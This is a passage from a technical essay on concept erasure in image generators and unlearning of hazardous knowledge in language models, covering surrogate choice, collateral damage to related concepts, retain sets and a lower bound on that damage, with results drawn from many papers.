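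The first term caused this version's failure on handwritten digits. The digit model, a variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that draws a picture from a code. Computing the exact likelihood of a picture would mean considering every possible code, so developers train with a lower bound that is easier to compute:

$$\log p_{\theta'}(x \mid c) = \text{bound} + \text{gap}, \qquad \text{gap} \ge 0.$$

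The gap measures how far the encoder's guess at the code is from the correct answer. Raising the bound is a safe way to raise the log-likelihood, which can never be below it. Lowering the bound may not lower the log-likelihood, because the gap may grow instead. If a picture of a zero has a log-likelihood of −100 and a bound of −105, training could push the bound down to −200 while the log-likelihood stays at −100. The encoder would then be worse, but only the decoder draws pictures, so the model could still draw zeros. A log-likelihood also has no lower limit, so the first term can keep growing until it outweighs the two terms that protect the other digits, which may be why those digits deteriorated.

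Heng and Soh therefore replaced the first term with

$$+\,\mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid c_e)}\bigl[\log p_{\theta'}(x \mid c_e)\bigr],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the surrogate's pictures. Training now makes those pictures more likely for the erased prompt, and a lower bound is enough for that.

Theorem 1 concerns this new term alone. Suppose that the original weights $\theta$ reproduce $p$ exactly, and let $\theta^q$ be the weights that maximise the surrogate term, without the two protective terms. Then

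$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\log p_{\theta^q}(x \mid c_e)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\log p_{\theta}(x \mid c_e)\bigr].$$

On average, the new model gives pictures of the erased concept a log-likelihood no higher than the original did. The proof adds and subtracts $\log p$ in the difference between the two sides:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\log p_{\theta^q} - \log p_{\theta}\bigr] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\theta^q}) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\theta^q}) \le 0.$$

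The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is zero because the original model reproduces $p$. Corollary 1 also assumes that the new model matches the surrogate exactly. The average log-likelihood then falls by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, so a surrogate that diverges more from the erased pictures produces more forgetting, as measured by this fall.

### An illustration with four images

Suppose only four images exist. Images 1 and 2 show springers, image 3 is a good picture of another dog, and image 4 is blank. For the prompt "English springer", the original model draws image 1 with probability 0.7 and image 2 with probability 0.3, so $p = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0)$. The table compares four possible surrogates.

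| Surrogate | $q$ | Chance of a springer | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the other dog | (0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01) | 2% | 3.99 |
| Mostly the blank image | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) | 2% | 3.99 |
| All images equally | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 50% | 0.78 |
| Mostly image 1 | (0.98, 10⁻¹², 0.01, 0.01) | 98% | 7.69 |

For both the other dog and the blank image, the calculation is

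$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.01} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx 3.99.$$

The sum includes only images that $p$ can produce. Once $q$ assigns 1% to each springer, how it distributes the other 98% does not affect the result. The corollary therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer either the dog or the blank.

The surrogate that mostly draws image 1 has the largest divergence, even though it produces a springer 98% of the time. The divergence averages logarithms, so the tiny probability of image 2 dominates it. No sensible developer would choose this surrogate, but it shows that a lower average log-likelihood is not the same as a lower chance of drawing the concept.

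An even spread over all images, the counterpart of uniform noise, does badly here because there are only four images. By contrast, there are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and uniform noise gives each a probability of $2^{-784}$. The divergence is then $784 \ln 2 - H(p)$, or about 543 nats minus the entropy (a measure of variety) of the erased pictures. Handwritten zeros look much alike, so their entropy is comparatively small and noise is very far from them. But a surrogate that draws only clean eights could be further away, because it might give zeros even less probability than noise does. The corollary therefore permits noise but does not favour it over a distant surrogate with usable outputs.

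A divergence taken in the other direction can distinguish the blank surrogate from the dog surrogate. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that produce an image in a single pass. It penalises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,r)$, where $q$ is the edited model's distribution and $r$ is the distribution of all the data, approximated by the original model's images. This penalty is large when the edited model often generates images that were almost absent from the data. If $r = (0.07, 0.03, 0.899, 0.001)$ in the illustration, the penalty is 6.60 nats for the blank surrogate and 0.07 nats for the dog.

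Choi and colleagues also tested their method on two-dimensional data with three clusters, one of which they wanted to erase. An earlier method moved the erased cluster's probability to places with no data, whereas theirs moved it to the two remaining clusters. Their penalty favours realistic replacements but not necessarily relevant ones. If the data contained many churches, a church would satisfy the penalty as well as a dog would.

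### Why guidance cannot restore the prompt

Mapping a concept to the empty prompt, unlike mapping it to noise, can still produce realistic pictures, because the original model produces them without a prompt, but the pictures are unrelated to the request. *All but One* describes a method that uses this mapping, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion. Guidance multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt by the guidance strength $\alpha$, and only that difference carries information about the prompt. If the edit makes $\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)$ equal to $\epsilon_{\theta'}(\varnothing)$ at every step, the difference is zero and the sampler produces what it would have produced without a prompt. Users normally increase $\alpha$ when a picture doesn't match their request, but that has no effect here because the difference it multiplies is zero.

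If the developer mapped whole prompts to the empty prompt, the rest of the scene disappears along with the dog. The other words in a longer prompt may still affect the picture if training covered only the name "English springer", because matching predictions for the name alone doesn't determine the prediction for every sentence that contains it.

The two predictions must also match exactly for the argument to hold. If the edit reduces the difference between them from 0.3 to 0.03, the prompt's contribution at the common guidance strength of 7.5 falls from 2.25 to 0.225. A user could restore it to 2.25 by raising the strength to 75. An edit towards the empty prompt can therefore leave some of the concept behind, and sometimes it doesn't erase the concept at all.

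Guidance can also distort a generic picture. The same weights produce the predictions for the erased prompt and the empty one, so an edit can change both. Suppose the original prediction for the empty prompt is 0.2, and training brings the erased prompt's prediction to 0.2 as intended but also shifts the empty prompt's prediction to 0.25. With $\alpha = 7.5$, the sampler gets 0.25 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −0.125, well outside the range of the two predictions. The difference that guidance amplifies here comes entirely from the shift in the empty prompt's prediction.

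*All but One* deals with this by training the difference itself. Leaving out its scaling factors, the loss is

$$\bigl\|\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_{\theta'}(\varnothing)]\bigr) - \bigl(\epsilon_{\theta}(c_s) - \epsilon_{\theta}(\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\bigl\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(\varnothing) - \epsilon_{\theta}(\varnothing)\bigr\|_2^2.$$

In the first term, the edited model learns the surrogate's difference from the empty prompt. If the surrogate is "dog", that difference points towards a dog, so a stronger setting gives a more definite dog. If the surrogate is the empty prompt, the difference is zero, and a stronger setting has no direction to amplify. The second term discourages drift in the response to the empty prompt, which keeps the generic picture realistic but doesn't make it relevant.

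### Kinds of useless output

Degenerate outputs differ in what they retain. The table compares them with a useful replacement, such as a generic dog asleep on a red sofa.

| Output | Realistic | Changes with the random seed | Follows the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No | Only in its pixels | No |
| Blank image | No | No | No |
| Broken object | No | Yes | Partly |
| Generic picture | Yes | Yes | No |
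| Useful replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a model produces noise, a blank image or a generic picture, it may be matching the surrogate the developer chose. A broken object, such as a dog with its parts scattered across the sofa, usually doesn't match the surrogate and suggests that training has damaged the features the model needs to draw things. *All but One* reports such "disintegrated" objects even for prompts unrelated to the erased concept. A generic picture is the hardest of the four to detect automatically, because it looks normal unless someone compares it with the prompt.

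A test that only checks whether the concept is absent can't distinguish these useless outputs from a useful replacement. In the four-image illustration, the blank surrogate and the dog surrogate both produce a springer 2% of the time, so both would score 98%. The training loss can distinguish them only if the surrogate is informative. A blank output is far from the surrogate "dog", so the erase term is large. But if the surrogate is itself blank, a blank output brings the erase term to zero, and neither the loss nor the test detects the problem.

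Heng and Soh judged their noise surrogate partly by how uncertain it made a classifier. For pictures from the prompt "0", the probability that the classifier assigned to that digit fell from 96.7% to 5.8%. The entropy of its answer, which measures uncertainty, rose from 0.10 to 2.19, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten digits. High entropy is a suitable check when noise is the goal, as it was here. It would be misleading for other surrogates, since a clear 8 would have an entropy near zero and look like a failure.

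Their tests on small photographs also show that a model can produce useless outputs for one prompt and good outputs for others. They mapped "airplane" to noise in a model with ten classes. On the other nine classes, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures improved from 9.7 to 9.1 (lower is better), though the generated pictures became slightly less varied.

In tests with celebrities, Heng and Soh used a realistic surrogate. They trained Stable Diffusion to draw "a middle aged man" when asked for Brad Pitt, then generated 1,000 pictures from 50 prompts containing his name. They compared the results with those of ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampler away from a concept without changing the weights. One program detected faces, and another estimated the probability that each face was Brad Pitt's.

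| Method | Pictures without a face | Average probability of Brad Pitt, if there is a face |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0.606 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14% | 0.005 |
| ESD | 35% | 0.020 |
| Selective Amnesia | 6% | 0.075 |

Selective Amnesia is the worst of the three erasure methods when judged by recognition alone. But ESD, which names no replacement, left out the face in about a third of its pictures, and some had nothing to do with the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion often produced distorted faces, and Heng and Soh suspect that this explains its very low score. If so, the recognition program counted broken faces as successful erasure. Measures of how much less often a class appears have the same problem. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, reversing the training removed 95% of ships but ruined the model's pictures, while their own method removed 85%.

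The celebrity results don't isolate the effect of the surrogate, because the three methods also differ in how they work. But within Selective Amnesia, the choice of surrogate determines the replacement. When Heng and Soh used "male clown" instead, prompts for Brad Pitt produced clowns in a variety of settings.

### When a blank result is acceptable

Some developers may care little about what replaces the concept. A company that must prevent nude pictures of real people might well prefer a grey square to any picture, because a blank result works like a refusal and it doesn't have to decide what the user should get instead.

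Realistic surrogates also carry a greater risk than blank ones that the replacement will resemble what the developer wanted to remove. Heng and Soh concede that one of the five Selective Amnesia pictures that scored highest for Brad Pitt might pass for him. Their results for nudity suggest the same risk. With "a person wearing clothes" as the surrogate, they generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a naked person", and a detector counted 245 exposed female breasts. The count was 1,389 for the original model and 55 for ESD, whose pictures were often unrelated to the prompt. They suggest that ESD does better because it exploits the way guidance works in Stable Diffusion, so its vague replacement may not be the reason.

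The case for blank results is strong when the whole request is for something prohibited, but weaker when the concept is one part of a legitimate request. A user who asks for a harbour at dusk in the style of Van Gogh can still use an ordinary painting of a harbour, but not a grey square. Blank results also do more harm than generic ones when an edit is imprecise. If prompts for other spaniels trigger the replacement by mistake, users get static instead of a generic dog, which would at least have been close to what they asked for.

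A blank result shows only that the model didn't draw the concept for that prompt. A different wording might still produce it, so developers who accept useless outputs for the sake of safety still need to test whether the concept can return.

### The same failure in language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they try to remove dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU changes the activations in one of the model's layers, which are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next. In essence, it minimises

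$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\theta'}(x_e) - k u\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\theta'}(x_r) - h_{\theta}(x_r)\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $x_e$ a text on the dangerous subject, $x_r$ an ordinary text, $u$ a fixed random vector and $k$ its scale. This is another two-part objective, with a random vector as the surrogate. An edit succeeds if accuracy on the dangerous questions falls to about 25%, the result of guessing among four options, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, stays high.

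*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this leads to nonsense. The paper assumes that RMU moves every token of a dangerous text to the same vector $ku$, apart from a small error. The later layers then receive almost no information about the question, so the scores they give to possible next words centre on the same values for every dangerous question. As with the empty prompt in an image generator, the content of the request barely affects the output.

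Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, criticise RMU and other earlier methods for lacking a clear target for the model's new behaviour. Their own method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the answers of a novice as the surrogate. It trains the model towards

$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P_\theta(x)\left(\frac{P_\theta(x \mid \text{novice})}{P_\theta(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta},$$

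which makes a word more likely if the original model would expect it from a novice and less likely if it would expect it from an expert. They also test fluency by having a second language model read the answers and measuring its perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model.

| Version | Accuracy on dangerous biology | Accuracy on MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
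|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |

RMU and ELM score almost the same on the two exams, but their answers are very different. Other results in the same paper show that the surrogate is not the only cause of nonsense. Without an extra term that trains for fluency, ELM also produced gibberish on Zephyr-7B, with a perplexity of 29.8, even though its surrogate was informative. Two much larger models didn't need the extra term. On Llama 3 8B, RMU didn't raise the perplexity, but it erased much less, leaving accuracy on dangerous biology questions at 49.4%.

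Perplexity can also miss degenerate outputs, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the targets for both erasure and fluency with random ones, perplexity was 9.5, slightly better than for the full method. The sample answer from that version repeated a single meaningless word with rising numbers.

*The WMDP Benchmark* treats gibberish as a good sign. An automated attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt got dangerous answers from an unedited model in fewer than 50 steps, but after RMU the model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Gibberish is a reasonable response to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous. But *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the erased subject in an otherwise harmless question can make such models malfunction,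 so people with harmless questions can get useless answers too.

More recently, *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tried other surrogates, adding either a random vector or one associated with truthfulness to the activations for dangerous texts. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with the random vector and 28.2% with the truthfulness vector. On Mistral-7B, it fell from 55.7% to 25.5% and 25.0%. The two vectors erased about equally well but differed in their effect on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods. On its single-answer questions, Zephyr-7B scored 39.0% before the edit, 38.4% with the random vector and 44.9% with the truthfulness vector. This is close to a real version of the four-image illustration, because the replacements differed even though the scores for forgetting were similar.

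Dang and colleagues also describe two methods that choose the surrogate to get better answers. One steers the model towards its response to questions about fictitious things, which it can't answer but can discuss coherently. The other, called ReVa, steers it towards refusing.

Some researchers now report coherence alongside erasure. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) do so in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* for a method that also edits the vectors representing individual words. But *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the older standard, describing the ideal model as one that scores about 25% on the dangerous questions and keeps its score on MMLU. A model that answers every open-ended question about biology with gibberish could meet both conditions.

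## How one erasure damages other concepts

A diffusion model uses the same matrices to turn "English springer", "Clumber spaniel" and "church" into keys and values, so editing a matrix for one phrase changes it for every prompt. Lu and colleagues treat these matrices as linear associative memories, which return an output for each text vector they receive. Similar vectors produce similar outputs, so changing the output for one concept also shifts the outputs for similar concepts.

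*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) measured this damage after erasing "cat" from Stable Diffusion with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small add-on modules. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the prompted concept in the generated images.

| Prompt | Original | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (erased) | 100% | 14% | 47% | 5% |
| Lynx | 94% | 75% | 69% | 12% |
| Tiger | 100% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
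| Panther | 84% | 42% | 68% | 15% |
| House | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Houses were unaffected, while the method that erased "cat" most thoroughly also did the most damage to the other cats. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same pattern with household objects. After erasing "cup", every edited model scored below 10% on cups, and accuracy on wine glasses fell from over 90% to under 50%.

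### The smallest edit for one concept

A single matrix is enough to show why neighbours suffer. Let $W$ be a key or value matrix, $e$ the text vector of the erased concept, scaled to length one, and $s$ the vector of the surrogate. The editor wants a new matrix $W'$ with $W'e = Ws$. If $\Delta = W' - W$ is the change, this means

$$\Delta e = W(s - e).$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. It fixes the dot product of each row of $\Delta$ with $e$, and the shortest row with a given dot product is a multiple of $e$, because any part perpendicular to $e$ adds length without affecting the product. The smallest edit is therefore

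$$W' = W + W(s - e)\,e^{T}.$$

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that reduces to this edit when there is nothing to preserve. UCE's full solution gives the same edit divided by $1 + \lambda$ when there is one erased concept, no retain set and a penalty $\lambda$ on weight changes.

For a neighbour with vector $n$, the output changes by

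$$W'n - Wn = W(s - e)\,(e^{T}n).$$

The neighbour's output thus moves by the distance between the erased concept's old and new outputs, multiplied by the neighbour's overlap $e^{T}n$ with the erased concept. The output of a concept perpendicular to $e$ doesn't move. Li and colleagues filter SPEED's retain set by the square of this movement, computed with a penalty on the size of the edit, which they call the "prior shift".

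An example with invented numbers shows how much the surrogate matters. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $e = (1, 0)$ and $n = (0.9, 0.436)$, so the overlap between $e$ and $n$ is 0.9.

| Surrogate | $s$ | Distance from $e$ | Neighbour moves by | Neighbour's new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.57 | (0.72, 0.98) |
| Unrelated concept | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.27 | (0, 1.34) |
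| Zero vector | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.90 | (0, 0.44) |

With the unrelated surrogate, the neighbour's new output points in exactly the surrogate's direction. If the surrogate were "church", a prompt for a Clumber spaniel would now produce keys and values close to those for a church. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect, because real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions and a neighbour keeps the part of its vector perpendicular to $e$.

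Using the zero vector as the surrogate moves the neighbour less far, but it removes everything the neighbour shares with the erased concept. For two spaniels, that could include most of what makes either of them a dog. The empty prompt is a different surrogate because the text encoder gives it a nonzero vector. Li and colleagues add a constraint to keep the model's output for that vector unchanged. How far an empty-prompt edit moves a neighbour depends on the distance between the model's outputs for the empty prompt and the erased concept. In tests by Bui and colleagues, the empty prompt disturbed other concepts about as much as unrelated surrogates did.

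### Separating the concept from what it shares

Some methods do use the equivalent of the zero vector. AdaVD leaves the weights alone and, during generation, subtracts from each cross-attention value its component along the erased concept's direction. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that this direction also contains structure that other concepts need, such as the brushwork common to several painters or the general shape of a face. Their method, CARE, subtracts along a different direction:

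$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^{T}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t.$$

Here $t$ is the erased concept's value vector, the $M$ rows of $B$ are the value vectors of concepts to keep, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily. A large $\gamma$ recovers AdaVD's direction, and a small one protects the kept concepts more.

In the two-dimensional example, with $n$ as the only kept concept and $\gamma$ close to zero, $d$ is perpendicular to $n$ and the neighbour doesn't move. But the erased concept moves only from (1, 0) to (0.81, 0.39), which is 0.9 times the neighbour's vector. A prompt for the springer would produce a slightly weaker version of the other spaniel. The closer the two concepts are, the less such an edit can change the erased one.

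Upman and colleagues report small improvements over AdaVD when they erased Snoopy. They measured side effects with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, in this case those generated before and after the edit. The FID was 4.4 for Mickey Mouse, compared with 5.7 under AdaVD, and 7.4 for SpongeBob, compared with 8.6. Snoopy was also slightly less recognisable than under AdaVD. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, the kept characters again changed less than under AdaVD, but Mickey was erased less completely.

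### What a retain set protects

A retain set changes the overlap that determines the damage. Let $N$ be the sum of $cc^{T}$ over the erased concept and all the kept ones. For one erased concept, and assuming $N$ has an inverse, UCE's solution moves a concept $p$ by this fraction of the erased concept's own movement:

$$\frac{\|\Delta p\|}{\|\Delta e\|} = \frac{|e^{T}N^{-1}p|}{e^{T}N^{-1}e}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound and conclude that a preserve term doesn't guarantee preservation. The fraction can be zero, however. If the retain set in the example contains just $n$, the solution is

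$$\Delta = (s - e)\,(1,\; -2.06),$$

which sends $e$ to $s$ and leaves $n$ exactly where it was. Li and colleagues' proof that UCE always has some preservation error overlooks such cases. Even with a penalty on the weights, the error is zero if every kept vector is perpendicular to the erased one.

Protecting one neighbour can increase the damage to another. Suppose a second neighbour, (0.9, −0.436), is missing from the retain set. Under the smallest edit with the sibling surrogate, it moves by 0.57, the same as $n$. Once the retain set protects $n$, the second neighbour moves by 1.14, because the edit must change the remaining directions more to get the same result for $e$.

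Exact protection is also harder to achieve in a real model than in the algebra. Zhang and colleagues require $\Delta c = 0$ for each kept vector $c$, as SPEED does. When they erased ten objects one at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on the other nine still fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. They explain that the text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes in information from other words, so the vector that reaches the matrix differs from the protected one. When they edited the embedding layers of FLUX instead, the average drop was 0.6 points. The ten objects include a church, a golf ball and only one dog, so these experiments barely test the effect on closely related concepts.

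Erasure can also damage unlisted concepts. *HOSE* (2026), which also erases within an orthogonal subspace, reports that erasing "tench", a fish, lowered accuracy on unrelated classes. It attributes the drop to features that appear with the fish in images, such as repetitive textures and watery backgrounds.

### Several concepts with one surrogate

Developers often send many concepts to the same surrogate, for example every artist to "art". If $e_1$ and $e_2$ both go to $s$, then $W'e_1 = Ws = W'e_2$, and subtracting gives

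$$W'(e_1 - e_2) = 0.$$

The edited matrix gives the same output for any two prompts whose embeddings differ only along $e_1 - e_2$. Mapping $k$ linearly independent concepts to one surrogate removes $k - 1$ independent directions in this way. The edit is meant to make the erased concepts indistinguishable, but kept concepts may also differ from one another along these directions, and those differences are lost too.

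Suppose, again with invented numbers and $W$ as the identity, that $e_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ is Snoopy, $e_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ is Mickey Mouse and $s = (0, 0, 1)$ is "cartoon character". Two other characters, a cartoon dog at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a cartoon mouse at (0, 0.6, 0.8), are meant to be kept. The smallest edit that erases both Snoopy and Mickey sends the dog and the mouse to (0, 0, 1.4), so their outputs become identical. Erasing Snoopy alone would leave their outputs as far apart as they were before the edit.

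Retain terms reduce this merging but make the erasure less complete. The difference between the two kept characters is exactly 0.6 times $e_1 - e_2$, so no matrix can preserve one difference and remove the other. UCE's least-squares solution shrinks both to 26% of their original size. Giving the retain terms ten times the weight keeps 78% of both, which leaves Snoopy and Mickey much easier to tell apart than the developer wanted. Forbidding any change to the kept characters makes it impossible to send Snoopy and Mickey to the same output.

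Separate surrogates avoid the conflict in principle. With "dog" for Snoopy and "mouse" for Mickey, $W'(e_1 - e_2)$ equals $W(s_1 - s_2)$, so the matrix still distinguishes dogs from mice. This argument is exact only for a single matrix. Other layers may preserve a distinction that this one loses, and editing for a new request may undo what an earlier edit protected.

### A lower bound on the damage

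*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no erasure method can completely avoid damaging other concepts if the erased concept overlaps with them inside the network.

They define overlap using the network's activations. For a prompt $p$, let $\Phi(p)$ be the output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step, averaged over the picture. The region $\mathcal{R}_c$ of a concept $c$ contains $\Phi(p)$ for every prompt whose picture shows that concept, and $\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}$ is the same region widened by a margin $\rho$. The entanglement coefficient of the erased concept $c_e$ is

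$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\Bigl(\mathcal{R}_{c_e}^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \ne c_e} \mathcal{R}_{c}^{(\rho)}\Bigr)}{\mathrm{vol}\bigl(\mathcal{R}_{c_e}^{(\rho)}\bigr)},$$

the share of its region that other concepts also occupy. It ranges from 0 for an isolated concept to 1 for one that shares its whole region.

Erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if, for every possible prompt, the edited model draws the concept with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The damage $\gamma$ is the average distance by which the edit moves $\Phi(p)$ for prompts about other concepts. The theorem says that

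$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}.$$

The constant $L$ comes from a smoothness assumption that when an activation moves by some distance, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most $L$ times that distance. The proof also assumes that a prompt in the erased concept's region is certain to produce the concept before the edit. Afterwards the probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so the activation must have moved by at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/L$. Finally, the proof assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. The activations for those prompts move at least as far, which gives the bound on the average.

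Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at about 0.174 by varying prompts in the unedited model. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, every activation in the erased concept's region must then move by at least 5.5. Multiplying this by the estimated $\kappa$ gives a minimum average damage of 4.4 for "horse" ($\kappa = 0.81$) and 1.5 for "castle" ($\kappa = 0.27$). They also measured how far activations actually moved when each of six methods erased "horse". One of these methods, TRUST, retrains only selected neurons. It moved activations by 15.8 for horse prompts, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for unrelated things.

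The assumption about shares is the weakest step. $\kappa$ is a share of the erased concept's region, but the proof requires a share of the prompts about everything else, and the two can be very different. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the horse samples. If mares were the only neighbour among 64 kept concepts, $\kappa$ would be at least 0.78, but at most one kept prompt in 64 would fall in the overlap. The bound is therefore more plausible for close neighbours than for everything the model can generate.

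It also concerns changes in the network's activations, which can shift without spoiling the image. Experiments are needed to show whether neighbouring concepts actually disappear.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" in turn. Using 50 prompts per concept, they estimated $\kappa$ as the share of the erased concept's activations that lay close to an activation for at least one neighbour. They then labelled the pictures using a classifier with 65 labels. In the table, "Erased" is the share of pictures that the classifier did not label as the erased concept when the prompt named it. "Neighbours kept" is the accuracy on neighbours as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

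| Method | Type of edit | Erased | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Solved equation | 81% | 89% |
| RECE | Solved equation | 99% | 56% |
| ESD | Training | 81% | 81% |
| SalUn | Training | 94% | 58% |
| EraseDiff | Training | 79% | 73% |
| CPE | Training | 100% | 72% |
| TRUST | Training | 94% | 76% |
| AdvUnlearn | Training for robustness | 99% | 72% |
| STEREO | Training for robustness | 99% | 18% |
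| SEOT | During generation | 83% | 85% |
| SAeUron | During generation | 78% | 59% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | During generation | 100% | 59% |
| SAFREE | During generation | 91% | 65% |

The SAeUron figures leave out "castle", and the STEREO erasure figure is the average of its results for the five concepts. No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbouring concepts. The damage was mostly limited to neighbouring concepts, since twelve of the thirteen methods kept unrelated concepts above 85% of their original accuracy, while STEREO kept them at 71%.

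The choice of neighbours makes these results look worse than they are. The neighbours of "dog" are puppies, Labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing dogs would want those gone too, and the theorem's definition of robust erasure requires it. STEREO kept only 2% of them, which is arguably a success. "Cat" is a fairer test because four of its five neighbours are lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs. AdvUnlearn erased cats completely and kept 72% of the neighbours, while STEREO erased 93% and kept 28%.

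The same problem complicates the evidence that damage grows with overlap. As $\kappa$ rose from its lowest value, for "castle", to its highest, for "dog", the share of neighbours kept fell steadily, from 32% to 2% with STEREO and from 83% to 63% with AdvUnlearn. But an edit that erases "castle" could reasonably spare its neighbours, such as palaces and fortresses, whereas the neighbours of "dog" are all dogs.

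Tests on five more concepts showed a weaker trend. Averaged over four methods, neighbour preservation fell from 65% for "snake" ($\kappa = 0.37$) to 59% for "car" ($\kappa = 0.83$). Erasure also varied widely in these tests, with ESD removing 98% of snakes but only 40% of trees. In the results that Wang and colleagues break down by concept, only "castle" and "snake", the two concepts with the least overlap, had results above both 90% erasure and 80% preservation. The researchers therefore suggest estimating $\kappa$ before an edit to predict how cleanly a concept will be erased.

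Wang and colleagues also measured how far neighbours' activations moved. Under STEREO, the average was 76 for "castle" and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. These results give weaker support for the theorem than they appear to, because they come from a different layer from the main estimates of $\kappa$. In that layer, "castle" has slightly more overlap than "cat" (0.39 against 0.36), yet its neighbours moved about a third as far. The estimate for "castle" also changes from 0.27 to 0.77 at an earlier denoising step. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of concepts rather than the values, and the ranking is broadly stable, but it does not hold for "castle" and "cat".

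### Results on SDXL and FLUX

The evidence from newer models is thinner. On SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD and only three concepts.

| Model and concept | Estimated $\kappa$ | Erased | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, cat | 0.65 | 99% | 91% |
| SDXL, castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85% |
| SDXL, dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77% |
| FLUX, cat | Not measurable | 83% | 38% |
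| FLUX, castle | Not measurable | 85% | 41% |
| FLUX, dog | Not measurable | 78% | 36% |

On SDXL, ESD damaged neighbouring concepts more when they overlapped more with the erased concept, even though it erased the most entangled concept least effectively. With only three concepts, the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six, so this result gives the prediction modest support.

FLUX processes text and picture together and has no layer equivalent to the one Wang and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion, so they estimated $\kappa$ another way. The estimate was close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so they could not test the theorem's prediction on FLUX. Erasure still badly damaged neighbouring concepts, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The overlap need not come from the text encoder. In T5, a text encoder that FLUX uses, the same kind of estimate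 showed no overlap for any of the five main concepts. Keeping text vectors apart may therefore not be enough to protect neighbours, because the image network can make the concepts overlap again.

### What the choice of surrogate can change

Wang and colleagues' bound depends on the original model's overlap, the strength of the erasure and the smoothness constant, but not on the surrogate. The linear formula suggests how the surrogate matters, because both results multiply a distance by an overlap. In the linear edit, the distance runs from the erased concept's output to the surrogate's, so the developer sets it by choosing the surrogate. In the theorem, it is the smallest distance at which the model stops drawing the concept. A sibling concept just beyond that distance should therefore do less harm as a surrogate than an unrelated concept far beyond it. A synonym within that distance would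 do little harm but wouldn't erase the concept.

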